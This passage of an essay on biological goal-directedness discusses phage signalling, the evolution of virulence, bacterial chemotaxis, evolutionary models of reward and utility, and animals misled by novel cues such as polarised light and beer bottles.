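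The infected cell shows more signs of pursuing a goal. Phage genes can persist through lysis or dormancy, and the route depends on the conditions, which is a modest form of plasticity. Lytic infections also raise the level of the peptide, which makes further lytic infections less likely, so there is a kind of feedback. But this loop runs through a whole culture, and no single phage receives a signal showing how far it is from a target. A bacterium with a dormant phage also passes the relocation test, but it would pass without the phage too.

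The infected cell does best on Dennett's test. Someone who asked what a dormant phage would do if it wanted as many descendants as possible could have predicted that it would respond to the peptide, and do so at a low level. Bruce and colleagues made this prediction by calculating what selection would favour, but both approaches give the same answer here. This is a success for the as-if goal because it led biologists to something they hadn't yet seen.

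No part of the infected cell seems to represent a goal, meaning an outcome to bring about. At most, AimR might be said to represent how things are, namely that hosts are scarce, because its state depends on the peptide and the peptide depends on how many bacteria are infected. A thermostat works to bring the room to the temperature set on its dial, but nothing in the cell works to bring the peptide to AimR's threshold, which only marks the point at which the phage switches.

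The response is also easy to trigger with a false signal. When Erez and colleagues added synthetic peptide to cultures with ten bacteria for every phage, it protected the bacteria from lysis even though the phages had plenty of hosts to infect. Animals respond to false signals too, but many can learn from the result. A phage that kills its host cannot try again with that cell, and nobody has found a mechanism that lets a dormant phage adjust its threshold after a mistake.

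The correction happens between generations. In *The arbitrium system controls prophage induction*, Brady, Quiles-Puchalt and colleagues (2021) report that deleting the AimR gene from the phage spBeta made it produce far fewer particles when it reactivated. When the damaged phages evolved in the laboratory, some lineages recovered almost completely through mutations in a different gene. Some phages happened to carry a useful mutation, and their descendants took over. A single animal that found a new way round an injury would give good evidence that it had a goal, but no single phage did this. The recovered phages did well without a working arbitrium system, so it isn't essential in the laboratory, although Brady and colleagues think it probably helps in nature.

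### Do viruses want to spare their hosts?

Whether selection favours a milder virus depends on how the harm the virus does affects its spread. People often say that a virus doesn't "want" to kill its host, since a dead host can't spread it, which implies that viruses should grow milder over time. Phages that go dormant when hosts are scarce fit this idea only in part, because they kill readily when hosts are common.

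The standard way to work this out goes back to Roy Anderson and Robert May, who set it out in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites* (1982). It uses *R*₀, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes:

*R*₀ = β*S* / (μ + α + γ)

*S* is the density of hosts that can catch the virus, and β is the rate at which an infected host passes it to each of them. The denominator adds the rates at which infected hosts die of something else (μ), recover (γ), or die of the infection (α, the virus's virulence). So an infected host causes β*S* new infections per day, and an infection lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) days on average.

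A virus that makes more copies of itself often both spreads better and does more damage. If virulence had no effect on β, the virus with the lowest α would always have the highest *R*₀, and the popular saying would be right. Suppose instead that β = *b*√α, where *b* is a constant, so that transmission rises with virulence but by less and less. Take μ + γ = 0.1 per day and *bS* = 2, with time in days.

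| Virulence α (per day) | New infections per day | Average length of infection | Share of infected hosts the virus kills | *R*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 8.3 days | 17% | 2.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 5 days | 50% | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.7 days | 83% | 2.36 |

The mildest strain has a long time to spread but does so slowly, while the deadliest spreads fast but soon kills its host. Selection favors an intermediate virulence, which under this formula always equals μ + γ, here 0.1. A strain with that virulence still kills half the hosts it infects. If transmission rose in direct proportion to virulence, *R*₀ would keep rising too, and the model would set no upper limit on virulence.

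*R*₀ is the right measure for comparing strains only under certain conditions, such as when the virus has been circulating for a long time and each host carries one strain. Early in an epidemic, when hosts are plentiful, a strain can outcompete others by spreading quickly, even if it uses up its hosts. Doekes and colleagues describe models and experiments in which a more virulent phage did better at the start of an epidemic and a milder one did better later.

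It also matters whether a virus's neighbours are its relatives. *Social Bacteriophages* (Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán, 2020) compares "prudent" phages, which use up bacteria slowly, with "rapacious" ones. The rapacious phages get most of the bacteria when the two kinds mix freely, even if the whole population then suffers. But groups of prudent phages can outlast the others when phages stay near their relatives. After researchers grew a phage called ID11 under these conditions, it became worse at attaching to bacteria. This gave the bacteria more time to multiply before infection, and the phage eventually infected more of them. Changing one amino acid in the virus's shell was enough to make it look prudent.

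### Rabbits, brains and COVID-19

The best-known evidence that viruses become milder comes from Australian rabbits. The myxoma virus causes only a mild disease in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but it is deadly to European rabbits. The strain that Australia released in 1950 to control European rabbits killed more than 99 per cent of laboratory rabbits. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected strains from the wild over the following years and found that somewhat milder ones, which still killed between 70 and 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits, soon became the most common. Mosquitoes carry the virus from sores on the rabbits' skin, so a rabbit that lived longer with infectious sores spread it to more mosquitoes. The mildest strains spread less because the sores they caused held less virus and healed sooner.

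The rabbits were evolving as well. Fenner's group found that one strain killed about 90 per cent of rabbits from a wild population that had not yet been through an epidemic of the disease, but only about a quarter of rabbits from the same population after seven epidemics. The virus then evolved in a new direction. In *Next step in the ongoing arms race between myxoma virus and wild rabbits in Australia is a novel disease phenotype*, Kerr and colleagues (2017) infected non-resistant laboratory rabbits with strains from the 1950s and the 1990s. Most of the 1990s strains caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system, similar to septic shock, which the older strains did not cause.

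The model helps explain this. If resistant rabbits clear the virus sooner, γ rises, and so does the best level of virulence. A strain well suited to the rabbits of 1955 might now disappear from the skin before many mosquitoes could pick it up. The match is rough, because the experiment measured harm in laboratory rabbits and selection had acted on the virus in wild ones. But it is enough to show that a virus can evolve from deadly to milder and back.

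Sometimes selection favours harm that doesn't help the virus reach another host, which is called short-sighted evolution. *Short-sighted evolution and the virulence of pathogenic microorganisms* (Levin and Bull, 1994) suggests that this might explain why poliovirus invades the nervous system, although it spreads from the gut and throat. Measles is a clearer case. In rare patients the virus persists in the brain and causes a fatal disease, usually years after the original infection. *Mutant fusion proteins with enhanced fusion activity promote measles virus spread in human neuronal cells and brains of suckling hamsters* (Watanabe et al., 2013) reports that mutations from such patients helped the virus spread between nerve cells. Within one brain, variants that spread this way leave more copies than other variants, but they have no route to another person and die out when the patient dies.

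The measles virus in the brain spreads from cell to cell, but this does nothing to help it reach a new host. This is a problem for the claim that viruses want to spread. One explanation is that selection acts on whichever copies are competing at the time, and nothing in the virus weighs success in this brain against success in the next person. That is simpler than saying that the virus has a short-term goal and is bad at planning.

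SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, hasn't become steadily milder either. In England, Davies and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Increased mortality in community-tested cases of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7* that the Alpha variant carried a risk of death about 60 per cent higher than earlier variants. Twohig and colleagues (2022) found in *Hospital admission and emergency care attendance risk for SARS-CoV-2 delta* that Delta, which replaced Alpha, roughly doubled the risk of going into hospital. Omicron, which then replaced Delta, was milder. Nyberg and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Comparative analysis of the risks of hospitalisation and death associated with SARS-CoV-2 omicron and delta variants in England* that the risk of hospital admission was about 60 per cent lower than with Delta, and the risk of death nearly 70 per cent lower.

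Omicron didn't descend from Delta, so this was not a case of one lineage becoming milder. Aris Katzourakis, who studies the evolution of viruses, argued in *COVID-19: endemic doesn't mean harmless* (2022) that viruses don't inevitably evolve to be more benign. He noted that most transmission of SARS-CoV-2 happens before the virus causes severe disease. If a patient has already infected others by the time they become seriously ill, their death does little to reduce the virus's spread, so selection does little to make the virus less deadly. Growing immunity can make a disease milder even if the virus hasn't changed.

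Some viruses do become milder some of the time. This is most plausible when a virus has recently moved into a new host and kills so quickly that it limits its own spread, as myxoma did in 1950. But that is no reason to expect any particular virus to become harmless.

### Are viruses social agents?

Some biologists would say that the focus on harm misses how much viruses do together. Brady and colleagues write that arbitrium confirms viruses as "sophisticated social agents in the microbial world". Domingo-Calap and colleagues describe other phages that seem to sacrifice themselves. Some bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which recognises and cuts viral DNA, and certain phages carry proteins that weaken it. The first of these phages to enter a cell is often destroyed, but it leaves the cell less able to fight off the next one. Some phages also cheat by using proteins made by others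 in the same cell.

Evolutionary biologists use "signal" and "altruism" to describe who benefits, though the words suggest intention. Following work on bacteria, Abedon counts something as a signal if it benefits both sender and receiver, as arbitrium probably does. If only the receiver benefits, it is a cue. The extra phages that make lambda go dormant may be only a cue, since they reveal how crowded the surroundings are and may gain nothing by it. If only the sender benefits, it is coercion. Biologists can sort cases by measuring reproductive success, without asking what a phage intends. Domingo-Calap and colleagues note that viruses aren't known to recognise their relatives. Viruses often help their relatives anyway, because the descendants of one virus tend to stay close together.

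Miller and colleagues make the much bolder claim that all living cells are cognitive and that evolution consists of cells solving problems together, a view called "cognition-based evolution". They say viruses are active partners in this, exchanging useful genes with cells and reprogramming how cells work. In their view, natural selection only filters variations that cells have already produced in response to their surroundings. As evidence that these variations aren't random, they cite a finding that the plant *Arabidopsis* has fewer mutations in its essential genes.

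They are right that viruses do more than cause disease. Phages that infect ocean bacteria carry genes for photosynthesis, which have moved back and forth between the phages and their hosts. Dupré and Guttinger add that phages gather in the mucus that lines animals' bodies, where they may protect the animal by killing bacteria. But the mucus also gives the phages many bacteria to infect, so selection could favour gathering there even if the phages have no concern for the animal. The result from *Arabidopsis* shows only that some genes mutate less than others. Showing that cells solve problems by mutating would require evidence that they tend to produce the mutations they need.

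This argument depends on a broad definition of "cognitive". Miller and colleagues define basic cognition as the ability to sense the environment and respond to it in a discriminating way. An infected cell meets that definition, but so does a thermostat. They also suggest that the empty, virus-like shells that some infected cells produce must serve a purpose, because so many viruses have kept the ability to make them. Domingo-Calap and colleagues are more careful about a similar case. Many viruses stop others from entering a cell they have already infected, which could be an adaptation or a by-product of the changes that infection causes in the cell.

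An infected cell senses AimP, responds to damage in its own DNA, and either divides or bursts, so a defender of viral goals could give up the claim about cognition and still hold that the cell is a single agent. But its parts evolved separately, with selection on bacteria shaping MazF and selection on phages shaping the protein that disables it. Although both sets of genes pass to the daughter cells while the phage lies dormant, a cell that bursts destroys its own genes, and only the phage leaves descendants.

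## How does natural selection give animals wants?

Unlike a phage, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can correct its course every second or so as it swims towards food. It has no brain either, so it shows that an organism can steer well without having anything like a want.

### Steering without a target

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" of about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, ending up pointed in a more or less random direction. The cell can't control that direction, but it can change how soon it tumbles again. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it keeps going the same way for longer. Biologists call this kind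 of movement chemotaxis.

The cell needs a short memory to tell whether the concentration is rising. Binding of the chemical to receptors on the cell's surface quickly lowers the activity of an enzyme that promotes tumbling. Other enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which brings tumbling back to its usual rate. Because the tags lag behind, they reflect the concentration a few seconds earlier. Suppose the cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run in each direction then brings the cell 4 micrometres closer, about twice its length.

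This is a kind of feedback, but nothing in the cell represents the food or its location. A bacterium goes back to swimming at random within seconds once the chemical is equally strong everywhere, whereas a salmon may keep swimming towards a stream that has dried up.

How strongly a chemical attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow, and chemotaxis may also help them spread into new places. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* lists aspartate, serine and several sugars as attractants, and leucine and metal ions as repellents. The paper notes that bacteria pause when signals conflict, and suggests that organisms deliberate when they settle a conflict that natural selection has not already settled for them. A pause is weak evidence of deliberation, since two signals acting on the same tumbling machinery could cancel out without it.

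Selection has shaped both what attracts *E. coli* and how it responds. If serine became a sign of danger, the species could evolve to avoid it, but nobody has shown that a single cell could learn to.

### What counts as reward

Animals that learn are more flexible. A rat can learn to press a lever for something sweet, even though rats didn't evolve around levers and selection can't have favoured pressing them. Selection could favour rats that found sweetness rewarding and repeated whatever had led to it. It therefore shapes what an animal finds rewarding, and the animal learns which actions produce that reward.

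Researchers model this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a signal called reward. A primary reward, such as sweetness for a rat, works without the agent learning its value. A secondary reward, such as money for people, gains its value because it predicts a primary one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that an animal's reward signals always come from inside the animal. Chocolate is outside the body, but the signal that makes someone reach for more is in the brain. Selection can therefore change what animals find rewarding by changing their brains.

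An animal can learn from reward without representing a goal. One kind of learner stores a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. It can become very good at finding food without predicting that an action will lead to food. Another kind learns what each action leads to and uses this to choose. Only the second kind represents the outcome, which is close to the difference that Dickinson's test is meant to detect.

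### Why not simply want descendants?

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but it gave them wants for food, warmth and status instead of a single wish for descendants. One reason is that an animal gets far more feedback about meals than about descendants. A person who eats three times a day for 50 years eats about 55,000 meals, and can often tell within hours whether a food was satisfying or made them ill. The same person may have a handful of grandchildren, born decades after most of the choices that affected them.

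*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) summarises a version of this argument by the economist Arthur Robson (2001). Robson considered agents that must learn from experience which foods are best in a new environment. If they cared only about descendants, they would have too few observations to learn from. Suppose that each child has a 50 per cent chance of surviving on one diet and a 55 per cent chance on another. By a standard statistical calculation, a parent would need to raise more than 1,500 children on each diet to have a good chance of detecting the difference. But an agent that likes the taste of useful nutrients can learn within a few days where to find them.

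Samuelson and Swinkels give a different reason, which applies even to an agent that makes only one decision. In their model, the agent can accept or reject an option, such as a risky chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and its probability is *p* if the agent accepts and *q* if it rejects. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them from imperfect signals. Let δ be its estimate of *p* − *q*. Economists use "utility" for a number that measures how much an agent wants something. Success has a utility of 1 here, and eating has a utility of *y* for its own sake, so the agent accepts when

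*y* + δ > 0

If the agent draws the right conclusions from its signals, the best *y* is zero, because it will eat exactly when eating helps. But suppose it always underestimates the benefit of eating by 10 percentage points. When eating would raise its chance of success by 5 points, the agent believes eating would lower that chance by 5 points, so it refuses. A *y* of 0.1 corrects this mistake. If the error varies between situations, no single *y* can correct it every time, and the best value is the one that works for close calls, where a small change in utility would change the decision.

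This explains why a want only has to make up for the part of an action's evolutionary value that the agent doesn't understand. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people don't need a separate want for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship can lead to it. They think selection can adjust a taste much more easily than it can build in the knowledge that would make the taste unnecessary. If people vary in how much they like carrots, selection can favour those whose taste serves them best. Giving them inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more complicated changes to the brain.

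Samuelson and Swinkels also use the model to explain temptation. Our ancestors could often tell when hunting was dangerous, but several years of plenty told them little about whether the next would bring famine. It might have been useful for them to trust their judgement about hunting but be slow to refuse food in front of them. Suppose eating a steak has a utility of 3, and leaving one uneaten in front of you has a utility of −4. Eating the steak is then better than refusing it by 7, so it would take a strong reason to refuse. A hunter deciding whether to set out would gain only 3 from the steak, so a weaker reason, such as a smaller danger, would be enough to keep them at home. This shows that temptation could be useful, but to show that selection favoured it for this reason, researchers would need evidence that it is strongest where people's judgement was least reliable.

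### Inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, compare natural selection to an employer that chooses a worker's preferences and then lets the worker decide what to do. They say this is a metaphor for a long process of trial and error. Neither side has enough information alone. The "employer" has information that stayed true over many generations, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy, and the individual has local information, such as where the prey is today.

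In their model an agent takes an action *x*, which leads to *y* offspring, adjusted for quality. They show that under certain conditions the following utility function makes the agent choose the best action:

*U* = *y* + α(*x*, *s*)

Here *s* is the inherited information, and α adds or subtracts utility for the action itself. The agent doesn't need to know *s*, because it acts on the wants that *s* has shaped. Rayo and Robson give the example of choosing a mate. Children benefit if their parents have compatible immune systems, but nobody is born knowing this or able to inspect another person's immune system. Compatible mates seem to smell good to people, so they can make a useful choice without understanding why. In their examples, the inherited information should count for more when it is more precise than what the individual can find out.

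Both models explain why people want food better than they explain why people might not want descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels's agent wants success as well as food, and Rayo and Robson's formula includes offspring, although they note that other formulas would also work. The reason most animals don't want descendants is probably simpler. A mouse can't want grandchildren if its brain can't represent them, even if wanting them would be useful. Selection could still favour mice that liked food and sex and protected their young.

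Economists have also asked why satisfaction fades. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007) assumed that happiness can vary only within fixed limits and that people can't detect very small differences in it. Under these assumptions, happiness is like a gauge with only a few marks, which is most useful when the marks are close together around the results a person can expect. A forager who usually finds about ten fruits a day needs to feel the difference between nine and eleven. If the forager moves to a place where 100 fruits is normal, the marks have to move too, so the pleasure of finding 100 fades.

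Someone who foresaw this might choose poorly between present and future benefits. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that selection could reduce the problem by separating the utility that guides a choice from the utility a person later experiences. This might explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. If so, the mistake helps them act, and correcting it might not have helped their ancestors.

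### Hunger as a distance

The economists' models treat the want for food as a fixed number, but food is worth more to a hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, connect reward to the state of the body. They start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each variable *h* has a set point *h**, which is its ideal level. The animal's drive, *D*, is the distance of its whole state from the set points:

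*D* = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The sum runs over all the variables, and *m* and *n* determine how quickly drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose a variable has a set point of 100 and a meal raises it by 10. If *m* and *n* are both 1, drive is just the distance from 100. At a level of 80, the meal reduces the distance from 20 to 10, so the reward is +10. At 100, the meal moves the level 10 away from the set point, so the reward is −10. Keramati and Gutkin's model accounts for several features of real behaviour only if *n* is greater than *m* and *m* is greater than 1. The last column uses *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, which makes drive the square of the distance.

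| Level before meal | Level after meal | Reward when *m* = *n* = 1 | Reward when *n* = 4, *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | +10 | +300 |
| 90 | 100 | +10 | +100 |
| 95 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 110 | −10 | −100 |

The simpler formula gives the meal the same reward at 80 as at 90, while the other makes it three times as rewarding at 80. That formula also makes food less rewarding to an animal with another urgent need. If the animal at 80 is also 20 units short of water, the reward for the meal drops from 300 to about 153.

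Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight, then collecting as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points. Suppose an animal's level falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100. With the simpler formula, it loses 50 and then gains 50, so without discounting its total is zero, the same as if it had stayed at 100. If the later reward counts for 10 per cent less, the total is −5, so the animal does better to avoid the shortage.

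The theory also explains how animals can act before anything is wrong. In one experiment, researchers injected animals with alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and on the first day their temperature fell sharply, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early kept it closer to its set point than responding only after its temperature dropped, as an ordinary thermostat would.

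Bodily needs don't explain everything that animals find rewarding. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) describes experiments in which hungry rats sometimes preferred exploring an unfamiliar place to eating, and crossed electrified grids to do it. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. These rewards don't seem to be secondary, meaning learned through association with a primary reward such as food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Secondary rewards also tend to lose their value unless the primary reward keeps following them, whereas exploration stays rewarding. Selection probably made exploration rewarding in itself because exploring helped animals find food and escape routes later.

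### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto used simulations to find out which rewards would be best for a learning agent. They kept fitness separate from reward, so an agent could score well on one and badly on the other. One of their agents lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness each time it ate but none for drinking. However, it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after each drink it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at every step.

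They tried 3,240 ways of rewarding this agent, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one gave it high rewards when it had just eaten. When it was hungry, it got −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst in this way. Agents that got too much reward for not being thirsty drank more often but ate too little. None of the agents knew at first where the water was. The best reward made water worth looking for, and each agent learned the route.

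In another simulation, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes during that time, so the agent practised and was ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play.

In a third simulation, the agent looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and couldn't see the worm until it got there. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other corridors. An agent rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because it got stuck planning as if the food would be where it had found it before. An agent that moved at random caught 60.5. With the best reward function, the agent caught 408.7. Most of its reward came from doing things it hadn't done recently, which made it search the corridors one after another.

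Rewarding the agent directly for fitness worked badly because the agent had limited abilities. Singh and colleagues say that an agent with enough time, an unchanging world and a reliable way of learning could do as well as possible with a reward based on fitness alone. Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion with a very different model, which strengthens the case that useful wants make up for what an agent can't work out.

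The simulations show what selection could favour, but don't show selection producing it. The researchers tried thousands of reward functions and kept the best, with no inheritance or mutation. They measured "fitness" by the amount of food eaten. They also chose how often the boxes closed so that running back and forth between them would yield more food.

David Ackley and Michael Littman had gone further in this respect in *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991), by simulating creatures that inherited one network that scored situations and the starting state of another that chose actions. During each creature's life, the second network learned to choose actions that led to situations the first scored highly. Creatures that survived and reproduced passed on both inherited parts with mutations, and populations that could both learn and evolve tended to last longest. Singh and colleagues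 object that this approach evolved secondary rewards directly and lacked a general theory of what makes a reward good. Still, the simulation shows that an inherited standard of success can evolve without anyone choosing it.

### Where do the set points come from?

Keramati and Gutkin's proof works equally well whether the set point is 100 or 60, so it can't explain why an animal has one rather than the other. Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that theories of this kind rely on evolution to explain the set points. During an infection, for example, the brain raises the set point for body temperature, so a person at 37 degrees shivers and wants a blanket. If fever helped our ancestors fight infections, selection would have favoured brains that raised the set point when an infection began. Selection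 would then have shaped the wish for a blanket by shaping the machinery that controls the set point.

Hamidi and Deacon think this explanation is incomplete, because selection can only begin once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. They look for the origin of such things in chemistry, where two processes that would each use up what they need and stop might instead keep each other going. They admit that this is far from a full theory of human agency. Their account isn't needed to explain why one animal likes more warmth than another, since both descend from organisms that already maintained and copied themselves.

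They also doubt that a single reward can represent every goal an animal might have. Suppose that foraging brings in 10 units of food a day with a 2 per cent risk of death, while hiding brings in nothing and is safe. An animal that wants as much food as possible but must keep its average risk to 1 per cent should forage on half of its days, chosen at random. If it instead adds up food and subtracts a fixed penalty for risk, sticking to one option is always at least as good as mixing them, and better unless the two score exactly the same. The mathematical point is fair, but whether animals have goals with strict limits of this kind is a question for experiments.

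It is much harder to explain how a genome could produce a want for something as abstract as status than a want for sweetness. Genes can specify a protein that binds to sugar, and nerves can connect the cells that carry this protein to the brain's reward system. No protein detects status, which depends on who defers to whom. A child has to learn this, and the brain cells that come to represent status may differ from one person to the next. Rayo and Robson show that selection could favour caring about what one's neighbours choose, which explains why such a want might be useful but not how a brain develops it.

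Hamidi and Deacon note that much of an organism's information is not in its genome but arises during development. For example, a gosling's genes don't need to describe its mother, because the gosling becomes attached to a large moving thing it sees soon after hatching, which is nearly always its mother. Konrad Lorenz, however, got goslings to follow him instead. People might similarly be born finding a few simple things rewarding, such as smiles and attention, and develop a want for status based on whatever brings those rewards.

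Another possibility is that status is only a secondary reward, which people value because it brings food, safety and mates. Rayo and Robson cite a list that treats prestige as something people want for its own sake. The test that worked for exploration might help, since a secondary reward should gradually lose its value when it stops leading to anything else. But that test would be hard to run on people, because status nearly always brings them something.

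## Do organisms pursue reproductive success itself?

Wants for food, sex and status helped our ancestors to leave descendants. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides say they think it is wrong, as a literal claim, that every animal's real goal is to leave descendants and that its wants are only a means to that goal. They quote a version of this idea from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested that the various social systems within a species all follow from one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

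### Carrying out adaptations

In their view, an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Selection built these programs because they worked well in past environments. They still help an animal reproduce only to the extent that its surroundings resemble those environments. Selection can't adjust a particular animal's behavior during its life.

According to Tooby and Cosmides, people wrongly conclude that the "goal" of evolution must also be the animal's goal because they confuse two kinds of feedback. One is natural selection, in which designs that reproduce well become more common. The other occurs in some brain mechanisms, which steer an animal towards a state represented in its brain.

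In Israeli kibbutzim, for example, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone with whom a person lived closely in the first years of life. Among our ancestors, those people were usually siblings, and children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. In the kibbutz, the same mechanism dampened interest in partners who would have been suitable.

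Someone who thinks that people maximise their reproductive success would have to look for a hidden advantage, perhaps that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy. Tooby and Cosmides complain that a determined researcher can always find such an advantage.

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) argues that counting an animal's offspring is a poor way to find out what its traits are for. Even if fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may have the fewest offspring, because they were the most seriously ill. Biologists can tell that the lens of the eye is for focusing light without comparing how many children people with good and bad eyesight have.

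In familiar surroundings, an animal that pursued reproductive success would often behave the same way as one that carried out its adaptations. Their behavior can differ in new surroundings, so most of the evidence comes from animals in places that humans have changed.

### Eggs on the road

Adult mayflies live for a few days at most, and in that time they must mate and lay their eggs on water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, watched six species beside a mountain creek near Budapest. Many females laid their eggs on the dry road next to the creek. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs on the road died.

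Kriska and colleagues suspected that the road looked like water to a mayfly. Light reflected off water is horizontally polarised, meaning it vibrates mostly in the horizontal direction. Many water insects find water by detecting this polarisation, but smooth, dark asphalt reflects light in the same way.

To test the idea, they laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a patch 10 centimetres square in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil, so shininess alone wasn't enough to attract many. In five counts of another species, 241 landed on the black plastic and only one on matt black cloth, so darkness alone wasn't enough either. Of these surfaces, only the black plastic reflected strongly polarised light the way dark water does.

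Cars attract mayflies for the same reason. Blaho, Herczeg and colleagues (2014), in *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces*, tested whether matt paint would attract fewer of them, since rough surfaces usually polarise light less. A matt grey surface polarised light less than the black ones but attracted 11 to 16 times as many mayflies. Blaho and colleagues suggest this was because the polarisation was more even across the grey surface, as it is on calm water, which these species prefer. If they are right, the mayflies were distinguishing between surfaces by a cue that no longer reliably led them to suitable water.

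### Better than the real thing

Artificial surfaces can attract insects more strongly than water does. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, report that natural water polarises 30 to 70 per cent of the light it reflects, whereas many man-made surfaces polarise 80 to 99 per cent. An insect that prefers the most strongly polarised light would therefore choose a car over a pond. Ecologists call this an ecological trap, in which a once reliable cue leads animals to choose a worse place over a better one.

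A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue that works better than the natural one. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, found several in birds. A herring gull chick gets food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill, but it pecks more at a thin red rod with white bands than at an accurate model of an adult gull's head. An oystercatcher will try to sit on an egg far bigger than its own. A preference for bigger eggs did no harm as long as no giant eggs existed, so selection did not favour an upper limit.

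In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. The males didn't leave until someone removed them, and one kept trying while ants attacked it.

These insects fail to reproduce, but they might still have the goal of reproducing, like the salmon whose stream has dried up. A mayfly might be trying to produce offspring but mistake the road for water. This is harder to believe of the beetle, because it didn't respond to plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Still, both cases mainly show that the insects rely on simple cues, and nobody can ask them what they would do if they understood the situation.

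Selection might correct the mistake over many generations even if no individual can. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues looked for signs of this in dragonflies and damselflies at four places in western Mexico, where satellite images showed 0, 10, 137 and 257 cars. At each place they set out trays, with and without water, that polarised light strongly or weakly. They expected insects living near more cars to be less attracted to the strongly polarising trays, but they found few differences. Most species at each place weren't attracted to those trays to begin with.

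This is weak evidence that selection has failed to act. The study used only one site for each level of exposure, so other differences between the sites could have hidden an effect. Also, nearly all the insects that came to the trays were male (130 of 136), and it is the females that lose their eggs.

### People who know better

People are better evidence than mayflies on this question because they can understand what leads to children and what doesn't. Sugar tastes just as sweet after we learn that it's bad for our teeth. Symons points out that our taste for it is an adaptation whether or not it still helps us reproduce.

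He also describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, using fieldwork by Robert Bailey. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco and cannabis, which badly damaged their health. Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day to earn a 12-hour supply of drugs. Heavy smokers gave up many chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. Symons sees no reason to look for a hidden benefit, because the drugs were new to the Efe and acted on brain mechanisms that had evolved without them.

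Contraception, which is often cited in debates about training AI, is an even clearer example because the people who use it know that it prevents pregnancy. Before reliable contraception, wanting sex was usually enough to produce children, and wanting to look after them did much to keep them alive. People still have both desires, but many use contraception to have sex without having children.

In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), Daniel Pérusse found that higher-status men in Quebec had more sex with more partners. Without contraception, they would probably have fathered more children, but they had no more than other men. Their pursuit of status and sex seemed to work much as it might have in the past, but it no longer led to larger families.

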